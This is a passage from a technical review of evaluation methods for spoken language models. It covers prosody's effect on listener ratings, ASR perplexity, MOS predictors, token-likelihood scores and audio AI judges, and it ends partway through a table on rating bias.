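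| Model 11 | yes | single value | 0.498 | 3.31 ± 0.23 | 3.76 ± 0.27 | 3.78 ± 0.46 |
| Model 12 | yes | random draw | 0.499 | 3.43 ± 0.20 | 4.04 ± 0.20 | 3.75 ± 0.48 |

The BLEU2 score measures word overlap. A speech recogniser transcribes the continuation, and the score reflects how many words and pairs of adjacent words the transcript shares with what the real speaker said next.

The intervals are wide. Models 9 and 10 differ by 0.44 in meaningfulness, with a combined margin of 0.47, and by 0.54 in prosody, with a margin of 0.67. Kharitonov and colleagues call model 10 significantly worse on all the ratings, but judging by these intervals, only the gap in sound quality (0.50, with a margin of 0.26) is clearly larger than chance would explain. That gap also complicates the explanation from prosody, because rough sound, as well as odd intonation, could have lowered model 10's meaningfulness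 rating.

Two models could share the same number of words with the real continuation and still differ in wording and grammar. The overlap score also takes the best of 20 continuations for each prompt, while raters heard only one, and the prompts came from a different part of LibriSpeech. Because the tokens don't depend on the prosody, researchers could easily run a cleaner experiment by generating one set of tokens and giving it both kinds of pitch and timing.

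Model 12 scores 0.68 higher than model 10 in meaningfulness (M-MOS), which is outside the margin of 0.45. This is better evidence that the handling of prosody affects M-MOS, but here the wording may differ too, because model 12 uses prosody to choose its tokens.

### Prosody helps to predict what comes next

Kharitonov and colleagues measured that benefit in a smaller model trained on LibriSpeech. Adding pitch and duration to its input reduced the average loss on the next token from 1.522 to 1.336, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 22% to 26%. The reduction is not due to chance, because repeated training runs of similar models varied by only about 0.002. Adding pitch and duration also reduced the loss when the model used CPC tokens, or correct phonetic transcripts in place of tokens.

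Prosody, including how long a sound lasts and how the pitch moves, therefore gives listeners evidence about what the speaker will say next.

Much of that evidence apparently comes from the most recent sound, though. In another pair of models, Kharitonov and colleagues delayed the prosody by one step, so that the transformer no longer saw that sound's pitch and duration. The benefit shrank by about 60%, from 0.188 to 0.076. The lost portion may reflect how one speech sound runs into the next more than it reflects vocabulary or grammar. Similarly, detailed acoustic input improved Flow-SLM's next-token predictions but made it worse at the language tests. In the large pGSLM models, prosodic input raised word overlap by only 0.010.

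This complicates any comparison between a speech model that has prosodic input and one that doesn't, because both the words and the delivery may change. Experiments in hearing research and psychology avoid the problem by keeping the words fixed. They help to separate three things that might happen when someone rates an oddly spoken sentence for its meaning:

- The listener misses some words and rates a sentence with holes in it.
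- The listener recovers the words, but doing so takes effort, and the effort lowers the rating.
- The listener understands the words without trouble but marks the sentence down for its delivery.

### Missed words

Laures and Bunton (2003), in *Perceptual effects of a flattened fundamental frequency at the sentence level*, took sentences such as "Ruth's grandmother discussed the broom", whose last word is hard to guess from the rest. They set the pitch of every voiced sound to the sentence's average and left the timing and the speech sounds alone. Twenty-one people heard the sentences in white noise, and another 20 heard them over a babble of 12 voices. The listeners wrote down the words, then heard the sentences again and rated how easily they understood them, from 1 to 7. These are averages over the four speakers in each experiment:

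| Background | Words correct, natural pitch | Words correct, flat pitch | Ease, natural pitch | Ease, flat pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 89% | 83% | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Babble | 98% | 87% | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The drops in ease were roughly 0.8 and 1.7 standard deviations. Most of the lost words came late in the sentence. For male speakers in babble, accuracy fell from 95% to 88% on the first word and from 84% to 62% on the last. The speakers had used slightly exaggerated intonation, so flattening it removed more than it would from everyday speech.

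*Musicians do not benefit from differences in fundamental frequency* (2017) also found that 60 listeners understood monotone sentences less well in noise. Flattening the pitch accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores (a generalised eta squared of 0.14). *The role of isochrony in speech perception in noise* (2020) reports that listeners in two languages recognised the most words when sentences kept their natural timing. Making syllables more evenly spaced helped only a little by comparison.

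All of these experiments used background noise. Anikin, Reby and Pisanski (2025), in *Nonlinear vocal phenomena and speech intelligibility*, tested sentences both with and without it. They added about five sudden pitch jumps to each sentence, which is close to what probably went wrong in model 10. Among 104 listeners in quiet, the jumps reduced the share of words correct by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.3). Among 99 listeners in loud street noise, the drop was 29 points (22 to 35). Roughness without unstable pitch did much less harm, and some kinds did none. When the speech was only digits, with nine possible answers, pitch jumps had little effect except in the worst noise.

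Wu (2019), in *Effect of F0 contour on perception of Mandarin Chinese speech against masking*, synthesised grammatical nonsense sentences with normal, reduced and exaggerated intonation but kept the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. In quiet, people recognised 99% of the keywords with every kind of intonation. Twelve listeners then heard the sentences against noise or competing voices and did best with normal intonation. The size of that effect is uncertain because the paper reports the same test statistic, exactly 12.000, for four different comparisons.

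Vojtech, Noordzij and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Modulating Fundamental Frequency and Speech Rate on the Intelligibility*, had 16 people transcribe and rate 16 synthetic sentences. The listeners understood more words when the pitch was flat, but rated the speech as more natural when the pitch varied, even if the variation didn't suit the sentence. The study is small, but it shows that naturalness and intelligibility can change in opposite directions.

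People who rate speech models normally hear the samples without added noise, so this evidence suggests that odd pitch alone should make them miss few words. But they could miss more when speech is rebuilt from semantic tokens, because its consonants and vowels are already blurred, which may make listeners depend on prosody as much as they do in noise. Generated speech also often strays from its topic, which makes a missed word harder to guess from context. Both problems apply to Chen and colleagues' token-only model, so missed words remain a plausible cause of its lower rating, though nobody has yet counted them.

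### Words recovered with effort

Listeners can get every word right and still have to work for it. Researchers measure this work by asking people how hard they found the listening, by timing their responses, or by tracking their pupils, as in the experiment that Hopton and colleagues used to test surprisal. The pupil measure is a percentage change from the moments just before the sentence:

dilation = 100 × (diameter − baseline) / baseline

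In *The impact of speech type on listening effort and intelligibility*, Simantiraki, Wagner and Cooke (2023) played four kinds of speech in noise to 26 native English speakers: ordinary speech, speech produced in noisy surroundings, ordinary speech made clearer by software, and synthetic speech. The synthetic speech was the hardest to understand at every noise level, and listeners rated it the most effortful. The effort ratings had a correlation of −0.87 with the share of words understood, so they added little to the transcription results.

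The pupil results were less clear-cut. Pupils dilated most for the synthetic voice in moderate noise. In the lightest noise, ordinary speech and the synthetic voice produced about the same average dilation. In the heaviest noise, ordinary speech produced more, perhaps because people stop trying when they can make out only 40% of the words.

A second experiment, with 31 Spanish learners of English, gives better evidence that equally intelligible speech can take different amounts of effort to understand. In fairly light noise, the learners understood as many words of the software-clarified speech as of the speech produced in noise, and rated the two about equally effortful. But their pupils dilated much more for the clarified speech.

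Simantiraki and colleagues summarise two studies by Govender and King that used speech in quiet, a condition closer to a normal rating task. In one, people doing a second task while they listened responded more slowly as the quality of the synthetic voice fell. In the other, synthetic speech dilated pupils more than natural speech did. But when the Spanish learners heard speech with almost no noise, the synthetic voice produced the smallest dilation of the four types of speech, even though it was the least intelligible. Simantiraki and colleagues suggest that learners may benefit less from the finer cues in natural speech.

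Govender and King took their synthetic voices from a 2011 competition, and the later experiment used a voice from the same generation of technology. The best recent voices are much closer to human speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4% of real recordings and 60.8% of AI clones, where guessing would give 50%. The older studies therefore probably overstate how much effort listeners need to understand good text-to-speech today. Speech language models are a different case, because many still lose prosody at the tokenizer.

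None of these experiments isolates prosody, because synthetic and natural voices also differ in their speech sounds. Laures and Bunton did isolate pitch and found that ratings of ease fell sharply, but their listeners were also missing words.

We also don't know how much a rater's effort affects their judgment of meaning. *Of Fluency, Beauty, and Truth* (Schwarz, 2018) reviews the theory that it does. People use *processing fluency*, the ease with which they take in information, as a cue when they judge other things. They find objects more beautiful when they are easy to perceive, and are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process. On this theory, a rater who struggles with a sentence may mistake the struggle for a fault in its content.

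Research on foreign accents gives this theory mixed support:

- In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* (2023), listeners judged speakers as warmer and more competent when listening took less effort. But the correlations were weak. Effort and intelligibility each explained between 1.59% and 6.66% of the variation in such judgments.
- In an experiment from *Investigating the relationship between comprehensibility and social evaluation*, English speakers rated Koreans speaking English. Putting the words on screen made the speech easier to understand but did not improve the ratings of the speakers.
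- *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (2026) reports that felt difficulty counted for more among listeners who believed that an accent reveals other things about a person.

The on-screen text resembles one experiment that would test Chen and colleagues' explanation, in which raters see a correct transcript while they listen. If the result also held in that experiment, showing raters the words would not be enough to raise a poor rating. It may well not hold, because judging a foreign speaker as a person involves attitudes that judging a sentence does not.

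### Words understood but marked down

In the largest experiments on delivery, Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) tested the effect of bad microphone sound. Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear* reprints the abstract. Listeners heard either a clear or a tinny version of a short passage, such as part of a job application, and then judged the speaker. The researchers chose a distortion that left the words comprehensible, and Scientific American reports that some of the more than 5,100 participants transcribed the recording as a check. Listeners judged the speaker less intelligent, credible, employable and romantically desirable when the recording was tinny, even when the voice was obviously a computer's.

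Cohen's *d* expresses such effects as a difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings, so a *d* of 0.5 is half a standard deviation. Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, lists the values for three of the experiments and adds a smaller repetition:

| Experiment | Listeners | Voice | Judgment | *d* |
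|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, experiment 1 | 600 | human | would hire | 0.35 |
| Original, experiment 4 | 1,200 | computer | would hire | 0.43 |
| Original, experiment 5 | 1,200 | computer | intelligence | 0.20 |
| Barnstone | 217 | both | would hire | 0.14 |

Barnstone's effect was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the original effect for a human voice. The original studies are much larger and deserve more weight, but the true effect may be smaller than 0.43.

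Barnstone also asked people how well they had understood the words. The average was 97 out of 100 for clear audio and 92 for tinny audio, a clear difference. The distortion may have hidden a few words, or people who understood everything may still have felt less sure of it, which would make their answers another judgment biased by sound quality. The transcription check in the original research guards against this problem better than a self-report does.

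Listeners in these experiments rated the speaker, whereas M-MOS covers grammar and content. *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy* (2025) comes a little closer to rating content. People heard the same stand-up material from the same comedian with and without café noise, and found it less funny with the noise. The noise made listening harder, so either effort or dislike could explain the result. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing* (2026), people who watched the news at double speed rated its credibility 7.03 out of 10, compared with 8.74 at normal speed. They also reported understanding much less of it (6.10 compared with 8.59), so missed words could account for some or all of the drop in credibility.

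Even the microphone experiments rule out only missed words as an explanation. Tinny speech may take more effort to follow, and the experiments can't separate that effort from dislike of the sound. They also changed sound quality, not prosody. Wu's quiet condition comes closest to testing prosody alone. Listeners recognised 99% of keywords throughout, but eight raters scored naturalness at 3.75 for normal intonation, 3.28 for reduced and 3.00 for exaggerated. The raters did not judge whether the sentences were meaningful, and such judgments would have been of little use because the sentences were deliberate nonsense.

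Still, even a small bias of this kind could produce the disagreement in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Their learned-feature model led the token-only model by 0.21 in meaningfulness, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so *d* is about 0.18. That is between Barnstone's estimate and the smallest of the three original effects. Applying an effect from job applications to speech continuations is rough, especially as Chen and colleagues told raters to ignore naturalness. But such a bias could have produced the 0.21 lead even if every rater had heard every word.

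### What a speech recogniser leaves out

Any method that scores only the transcript will give two performances of a sentence the same score if their transcripts match, even though listeners might need three attempts to follow one while the other sounds like a professional narrator. The score therefore cannot reflect how much effort a performance takes to follow or how much listeners dislike it.

Missed words are different, because a recogniser can miss them too. Its results track listeners' results well when the speech sounds themselves deteriorate, as the GSLM study found with rebuilt recordings. Odd prosody is more likely to make the recogniser and listeners disagree. Most of the information that distinguishes one speech sound from another lies in the *formants*, the bands of frequencies that the mouth and throat strengthen. Anikin and colleagues note that people can follow synthetic speech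 made only of a few pure tones that trace the formants. Flattening the pitch leaves the formant information largely intact, so a recogniser can still use it.

People also depend on pitch and timing for tasks such as telling where words begin and which ones matter, and they have to do this as the speech goes by. Many recognisers process a whole stretch of audio at once, so a later word can help identify an earlier one. Recognisers also don't tire or lose interest. A recogniser could therefore produce a good transcript of speech that people find hard to follow, as Chen and colleagues believe happened with Whisper and the token-only model.

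The pGSLM results fit this account, since models 9 and 10 had almost identical word overlap when measured from transcripts, but listeners rated them 0.44 apart. The next step would be to render one set of generated tokens with good and bad prosody and count the errors that people and a recogniser make on each version. If people miss more words in the bad version and the recogniser doesn't, missed words explain at least part of the gap. If neither misses more words and the ratings still fall, the cause must be the effort of listening or dislike of the prosody.

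## Automatic scores computed on the generated speech

Like the paired tests, scoring the generated speech needs no listeners, but it also covers what those tests leave out, such as the random draws and the decoder. Researchers grade a transcript of the speech, predict a listener's rating from the audio, measure how probable the speech is under a second speech model, or ask a general-purpose AI model to grade the audio. Some of these scores don't show whether the speech contains real words.

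### Perplexity of the transcript

An ASR perplexity depends on a whole chain of systems. For GSLM2, Higuchi and colleagues computed it like this:

1. They cut 1,024 LibriSpeech recordings at the word boundary nearest the three-second mark and kept each opening as a prompt.
2. The speech model continued each prompt for up to ten seconds, and a vocoder turned the tokens into sound.
3. Qwen3-Omni, a general audio-language model, transcribed the continuation.
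4. Software removed capitals and punctuation and spelled out numbers.
5. Llama-3.2-1B, a small text model, read the correct transcript of the prompt and assigned a probability to each text token of the continuation.

If those tokens are w₁ to wₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 100 means that the text model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely ones. A poor vocoder, a speech recognition error or an ungrammatical sentence can each raise the perplexity, and the score doesn't show which one did. Higuchi and colleagues warn that their measures may mix these errors together. They also report the median over the recordings, so the severity of the worst continuations has little effect on the result.

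Predictable text gets a lower, and therefore better, perplexity, and a phrase is very predictable when it repeats the text just before it. If a continuation has 20 words and the text model gives each new word a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100. If the speech model instead generates only five new words and then repeats them three times, the repeated words might each get a probability of 0.8, and the perplexity falls to about 4. Low temperatures encourage this kind of loop, as when GSLM kept repeating "the property", so a researcher can improve a model's perplexity by turning the temperature down.

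To prevent this, Higuchi and colleagues chose each model's temperature so that its transcripts repeated themselves about as much as real speech. They counted repeated words and repeated pairs of adjacent words, divided each rate by the rate in real continuations, and averaged the two ratios:

repetition = ½ × (word repeats / real word repeats + pair repeats / real pair repeats)

The target is 1. At the largest data size in this comparison, 60,000 hours, that meant a temperature of 1.20 for the text model and 1.59 for GSLM2. (GSLM2 draws six tokens at each step, and the temperature falls to half its starting value by the sixth.)

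The calibration is imperfect. A model that repeats words 20% too often and word pairs 20% too rarely also scores 1. The count covers only the first 15 words, while continuations average about 30, so a loop that starts later isn't counted but still lowers the perplexity.

A transcript contains no prosody, and its words may differ from those spoken. Recognisers learn which words usually go together, so when a speech model says "the dof barked", a good recogniser may well write "dog". De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025), in *Are These Even Words?*, found signs of this when they paired two recognisers with the text model GPT-2. They compared perplexity on transcripts of noisy speech with the share of speech sounds that the noise had made unrecognisable to a phoneme classifier. The correlation was 0.45 with transcripts from QuartzNet, the weaker recogniser, and 0.14 with those from Parakeet,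 the stronger one. The researchers attribute the difference to Parakeet handling noise so well that GPT-2 still receives fairly coherent text. Better recognition can therefore make ASR perplexity a worse measure of how clear the speech is.

### Two transcript scores that disagree

Perplexity doesn't distinguish a sensible continuation from a bland one, so Higuchi and colleagues also had a language model, Prometheus 2, grade the transcripts from 1 to 5 on coherence and fit with the prompt. A 3 means the main meaning comes through despite a substantive defect or several local errors, and a 5 means no identifiable defect in meaning.

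Here are both scores for GSLM2 and the text model trained on transcripts of the same audiobooks. Lower perplexities and higher grades are better.

| Hours of training speech | Perplexity, text model | Perplexity, GSLM2 | Grade, text model | Grade, GSLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 690.0 | 583.5 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| 6,000 | 331.0 | 326.9 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 172.7 | 189.1 | 2.87 | 3.05 |

The text model has better perplexity but a worse grade at 60,000 hours, and worse perplexity but a better grade at 600 hours. The two scores agree only in the middle row, where the perplexities are too close to tell apart. The gaps in the first and last rows are much larger than the variation over ten runs, so random sampling doesn't explain the disagreements.

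Higuchi and colleagues suggest that speech models, which work in much smaller units than text models, keep neighbouring words more coherent, and that the judge gives higher grades for this. At 60,000 hours, GSLM2 produced 33% more continuations with a grade of 4 or 5.

How the transcripts were produced may also affect the scores. The text model's output goes straight to the scorers, while GSLM2's passes through a vocoder and a recogniser first. Prometheus 2 is instructed to overlook isolated transcription errors, but those errors still raise perplexity, which would produce the pattern in the last row. This would not explain the first row, where the recogniser may have turned mumbled speech into more probable words than a weak text model writes. Without listener ratings, it is unclear which score is more reliable.

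Forgiving transcription errors can also mean overlooking mispronunciations that a listener would have heard. If GSLM2 mispronounces a word, the transcript shows a wrong word, and the judge cannot tell whether GSLM2 or the recogniser caused the error.

### Predicted ratings and token likelihoods

Other scores don't use a transcript. A *MOS predictor* is a network trained on recordings that people have rated, to predict the rating a new recording would get. Training one requires many ratings. To avoid this, Maiti, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *SpeechLMScore*, converted generated speech to tokens and took the mean log-probability of those tokens under a separate speech language model. The calculation is the same as on sWUGGY, but the recording comes from the system being tested. They reported a promising correlation with human ratings.

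How well either kind of score works depends heavily on which speech it has to grade. Ulgen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis*, compared several scores on two collections of rated speech. VoiceMOS includes many older systems, some of them noisy or robotic, and SOMOS consists of newer neural synthesisers. These are system-level correlations with MOS, with signs arranged so that positive means agreement:

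| Score | VoiceMOS | SOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOS, a MOS predictor | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| SpeechLMScore | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Token likelihood with more phonetic tokens | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Word error rate | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| TTScore-int | 0.51 | 0.72 |

UTMOS is far ahead on VoiceMOS, where it was trained on ratings from the same collection, but second to last on SOMOS. Part of the drop may be due to range restriction, since SOMOS has fewer very bad systems to detect. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) notes the same weakness in the 2024 VoiceMOS Challenge, where most predictors struggled to rank the systems in a high-quality subset.

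TTScore-int is Ulgen and colleagues' own measure of intelligibility. It also averages log-probabilities of tokens, but the model that supplies them has read the intended text:

TTScore-int = (1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens, text)

An unusual sentence therefore loses marks only for not sounding like its text. But most of the improvement over SpeechLMScore on SOMOS comes from the choice of tokens. Ulgen and colleagues' own version of SpeechLMScore had a correlation of 0.17. Taking tokens from a deeper layer of HuBERT and using 500 clusters instead of 50 raised the correlation to 0.62, and adding the text raised it to 0.72.

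Speech continuation has no reference text, but a researcher could supply the recogniser's transcript instead. If the recogniser had corrected "dof" to "dog", this might even expose the correction, because "dof" is an unlikely pronunciation of "dog", but it would need testing.

A companion score, TTScore-pro, does the same with tokens that mostly encode pitch. It fell when the researchers turned a recording's pitch contour upside down or reversed it in time. Its correlation with MOS was 0.45 on VoiceMOS and 0.25 on SOMOS. That is weak, though two standard measures that compare pitch with a reference recording had correlations close to zero on SOMOS.

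### Errors that MOS predictors overlook

A correlation across systems doesn't reveal which faults a predictor notices. Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, introduced faults one at a time. In Japanese, the pattern of high and low pitch in a word can change its meaning. The researchers had a synthesiser speak sentences with some of these patterns swapped, and 15 native speakers rated how natural they sounded:

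| Phrases with the wrong accent | Listeners | UTMOSv2 | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.56 | 3.81 |
| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.62 | 3.74 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.61 | 3.84 |

Listeners lowered their ratings by 1.84 points. None of the six predictors' scores changed by more than 0.1, and UTMOSv2's score rose slightly. The same predictors handled clipping, noise and heavy MP3 compression well, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 across seven conditions.

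Five of the six predictors also gave higher scores to lower voices. Across 20 speakers reading the same sentences, the correlation between the predictors' scores and average pitch ranged from −0.53 to −0.79, compared with −0.06 for listeners. So if two speech models use different voices, a predictor may score one higher just because its voice is lower.

None of the predictors had been trained on Japanese speech, so they might do better on English. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides an English test covering ten kinds of error, including wrong speech sounds, stress on the wrong syllable, odd intonation and glitches. Three linguists marked whether each of 860 clips contained each kind of error.

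They report Kendall correlations, which are hard to read here. With half the clips faulty, even a perfect continuous score could reach only about 0.71. Converting their figures for UTMOSv2 gives the share of pairs in which it scored the faultless clip above the faulty one, where guessing would give 50%:

- 77% for unsuitable speed
- 72% for glitches
- 70% for wrong intonation
- 56% for stress on the wrong syllable
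- 50% for wrong speech sounds

The result for intonation looks better than the one for Japanese accent, but the errors were made differently. Bamgbose and colleagues edited the pitch of finished recordings, which can leave traces in the sound, while Takagi and colleagues had the synthesiser produce the wrong accent. The wrong stress and wrong speech sounds in English also came from a synthesiser, and no predictor detected either reliably. The predictors probably respond more to damaged audio than to bad prosody. If so, they would fail to detect much of what a speech language model gets wrong, because its decoder can produce clean audio from poor tokens.

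### Fluent nonsense

De Oliveira and colleagues tested an extreme case by having a diffusion model generate speech guided only by a speaker's voice. The speech was clear, fluent and made of speech-like sounds, but it had no words. They compared the scores of this speech with those of real TED talks.

UTMOSv2 and another MOS predictor, DistillMOS, couldn't separate the nonsense from the talks, and neither could SpeechLMScore. For the MOS predictors this isn't quite a failure, since they predict naturalness and the nonsense, which nobody rated, may have sounded natural. It is a serious problem for anyone who treats such a score as a measure of overall quality. The result is harder to excuse for SpeechLMScore, which uses a language model. Its tokens come from an early layer of HuBERT, which holds more acoustic detail and less information about the words. Moving to a deeper layer helped but didn't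 solve the problem.

TWIST did much better when de Oliveira and colleagues used it to score the speech, perhaps because it started from a trained text model. A speech recogniser followed by GPT-2 also did much better.

The researchers also had ten people transcribe 125 clips from systems that generate speech from silent video of a speaker's lips. These are the correlations between each score and the share of words people got wrong:

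| Score | Correlation with listeners' errors |
|---|---|
| QuartzNet and GPT-2 | 0.59 |
| TWIST | 0.58 |
| Chen and colleagues' learned-feature model | 0.55 |
| Parakeet and GPT-2 | 0.50 |
| SpeechLMScore | 0.32 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.15 |
| DistillMOS | 0.01 |

With 125 clips, the top four are too close to rank, but all are well ahead of the MOS predictors. The learned-feature model scored lower than the token-only model on sWUGGY, but its token probabilities are still a useful measure of intelligibility in other systems' speech. Token likelihood is not safe to use alone because, like ASR perplexity, it favours predictable output, so a repetitive model can score well.

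### Judges that take audio

Several commercial and open AI models accept audio, so a researcher can ask them to grade a recording. The best evidence on how well this works for spoken replies comes from *WavAlign*, by Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the learned-feature model. In *WavAlign*, two spoken dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, answered 40 prompts about eight times each. People rated the meaning of each reply from the transcript alone and its delivery from the audio alone, and five AI judges also rated both.

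For choosing between replies, the relevant figure is the rank correlation within each prompt, averaged over prompts:

| Judge | Meaning, VITA | Delivery, VITA | Meaning, Kimi | Delivery, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
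| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Every judge did worse on delivery than on meaning. Part of the gap comes from range restriction, because eight replies from one model differ more in what they say than in how they sound. The variance of the human ratings within a prompt was 1.07 for meaning and 0.39 for delivery with VITA, and 0.91 and 0.51 with Kimi. For Gemini 3 Flash, a rough calculation suggests that the smaller spread alone would cut a correlation of 0.70 to about 0.51 with VITA and 0.59 with Kimi. The actual correlations are lower, especially with VITA, so the judge probably is worse at delivery, but by less than the gap in the table.

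The judges' absolute grades are even less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the delivery of VITA's replies averaged 1.1 points below the human raters' scores, while GPT-4o Audio's averaged 0.5 points above them. Two papers that used different judges could therefore report scores 1.6 points apart for the same speech.

The agreement on meaning is with people who *read* the replies, so a judge could match them perfectly and still disagree with the listeners whose ratings produce an M-MOS.

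Audio judges are particularly weak at assessing prosody. Bamgbose and colleagues tried four judges with several prompts, and none reliably detected wrong intonation with any prompt. The linguists agreed only moderately about intonation, which makes detection harder to show. For other errors, the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When asked simply how natural a clip was, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected wrong speech sounds only if it also had the transcript, with a correlation of 0.41. When the prompt described all ten kinds of error, the correlation was 0.40 without the transcript. When the researchers asked for ten separate grades, two of the four judges gave nearly every clip full marks.

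Extra text in the prompt can also mislead a judge. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave six judges a recording and a written description that included a wrong emotion label, supposedly from a classifier. Gemini 3 Flash named the right emotion 47% of the time from audio alone but only 10% with the wrong label added, and four other judges also scored 10% or less with that label. When the wrong label named the *language* instead, the four judges that could identify languages well from audio ignored it. The judges apparently copy the text when they can't work out the answer from the sound, and the evidence on delivery suggests that this will happen often with prosody.

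Asking which of two clips is better avoids the problem of absolute grades, but the answer can depend on the order in which the clips are played. Park and colleagues played 60 pairs of clips in both orders and asked which clip sounded more natural. Listeners' ratings of the two clips differed by at least one point, and by 1.7 on average, so these were easy pairs. A judge that picks the first clip in both orders has given contradictory answers.

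| Judge | Same position both times | Chose the clip listeners preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-Audio | 76% | 52% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87% | 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 87% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 100% | 50% |

Only Gemini 3 Flash is clearly useful here. Most of its errors come from pairs where it chose the same position in both orders, which makes it right exactly half the time. In the other 58% of pairs, it must have chosen the better clip about 83% of the time, so playing both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts would help. Averaging over many pairs would also help if the remaining errors are random. But Chen and colleagues' learned-feature and token-only models differ by only 0.41 in naturalness, about a quarter of the average gap in this test.

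For narrow questions such as whether a voice stays the same, a specialised tool like Hsu and colleagues' embedding judge may be a better choice. For the broader scores, this is how they compare:

| Method | Responds to | Misses | Measured agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR perplexity | Predictable wording | Prosody, voice, words the recogniser repairs, repetition | 0.92 across nine GSLM systems, 0.105 across single clips in Kando and colleagues' study |
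| Language model grading a transcript | Coherence and fit with the prompt | Prosody, voice, mispronunciations that look like transcription slips | Not measured in the GSLM2 evaluation |
| MOS predictor | Noise, distortion, glitches | Wrong or invented words, misplaced stress and accent | UTMOS: 0.94 on VoiceMOS, 0.53 on SOMOS |
| SpeechLMScore | Typical sequences of sounds | Fluent nonsense | 0.58 on VoiceMOS, 0.12 on SOMOS |
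| TTScore-int | Match between sounds and a known text | Prosody, and any speech without a known text | 0.51 on VoiceMOS, 0.72 on SOMOS |
| TTScore-pro | Match between pitch and a known text | Most other aspects of delivery | 0.45 on VoiceMOS, 0.25 on SOMOS |
| Audio judge grading one reply | Meaning, some word errors | Intonation, much of the delivery | Within a prompt: 0.38 to 0.70 for meaning, 0.09 to 0.51 for delivery |
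| Audio judge comparing two clips | Large differences in quality, position in the prompt | Smaller differences | Picked the better-rated clip 48% to 69% of the time |

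## How far listener ratings can be trusted

Listeners hear what a user would hear, which is a reason to trust them when they disagree with sWUGGY. But their ratings also depend on how researchers run the test. The GSLM study provided an early reason for caution, because its listeners rated one system's speech as highly as real English text read by a synthesiser.

### A model rated level with real text

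That system used HuBERT tokens from 200 clusters. Lakhotia and colleagues compared it with real text and with a text model trained on a speech recogniser's transcripts. Lower perplexities and higher ratings are better.

| Source of the words | Perplexity, unprompted | M-MOS, unprompted | Perplexity, prompted | M-MOS, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 154.5 | 4.02 | 154.5 | 4.26 |
| Text model | 178.4 | 3.91 | 162.8 | 4.38 |
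| HuBERT, 200 clusters | 289.4 | 4.01 | 262.4 | 4.32 |

The HuBERT system's transcripts were far less probable than real English, yet listeners rated the two the same. Another of the nine systems, CPC with 100 clusters, averaged 3.65 for unprompted speech, though one of its transcripts begins "but it is attendant from the people to defend himself from this information". These ratings would be hard to explain if M-MOS measured only meaning.

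The apparent tie with real text is uncertain because the intervals are wide, averaging ±0.29 for unprompted speech and ±0.61 for prompted speech. These results would still be possible if real text were better by 0.4 points without a prompt, or by 0.8 with one.

The perplexities and the ratings also come from different samples. Lakhotia and colleagues measured perplexity at the temperature where a system's output was as varied as real text. Listeners typically heard speech generated at a lower temperature, and its perplexity was probably between 154 and 289.

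Lower temperatures can make a system repeat itself, which ratings of single clips don't reveal. At a temperature of 0.7, the CPC system kept producing garbled versions of the announcement that opens LibriVox audiobooks. Each version sounds like a passable sentence on its own, so only someone who listens to many clips would notice the repetition.

A similar model did much worse in later ratings. Chen and colleagues trained their token-only model on ten times as much speech, also with 200 HuBERT clusters, and listeners rated it 0.70 below human recordings for meaningfulness. The two studies worded the question differently, and Chen and colleagues compared the model with a human voice instead of a synthesiser. So GSLM's tie with real text is poor evidence that its speech was as meaningful as real text, and M-MOS can't be treated as a measure of meaning alone.

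### The other systems in the test

People tend to use the whole rating scale, however good the samples are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with a test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, a few of them natural speech. They then had 200 new listeners separately rate the best-rated half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of those systems.

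In the large test, nobody gave the lowest mark to any sample from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those 11 often gave that mark. One system's average fell by 1.28 points. Part of that drop is probably regression to the mean, because a system that reached the top group partly by luck will usually score lower the next time. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original ranking was unreliable.

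The smaller tests also revealed differences that the large one had hidden. These figures all concern the same top 11 systems, which form 55 pairs:

| Systems in the test | Pairs with a significant difference | Rank correlation with the large test |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 2 | – |
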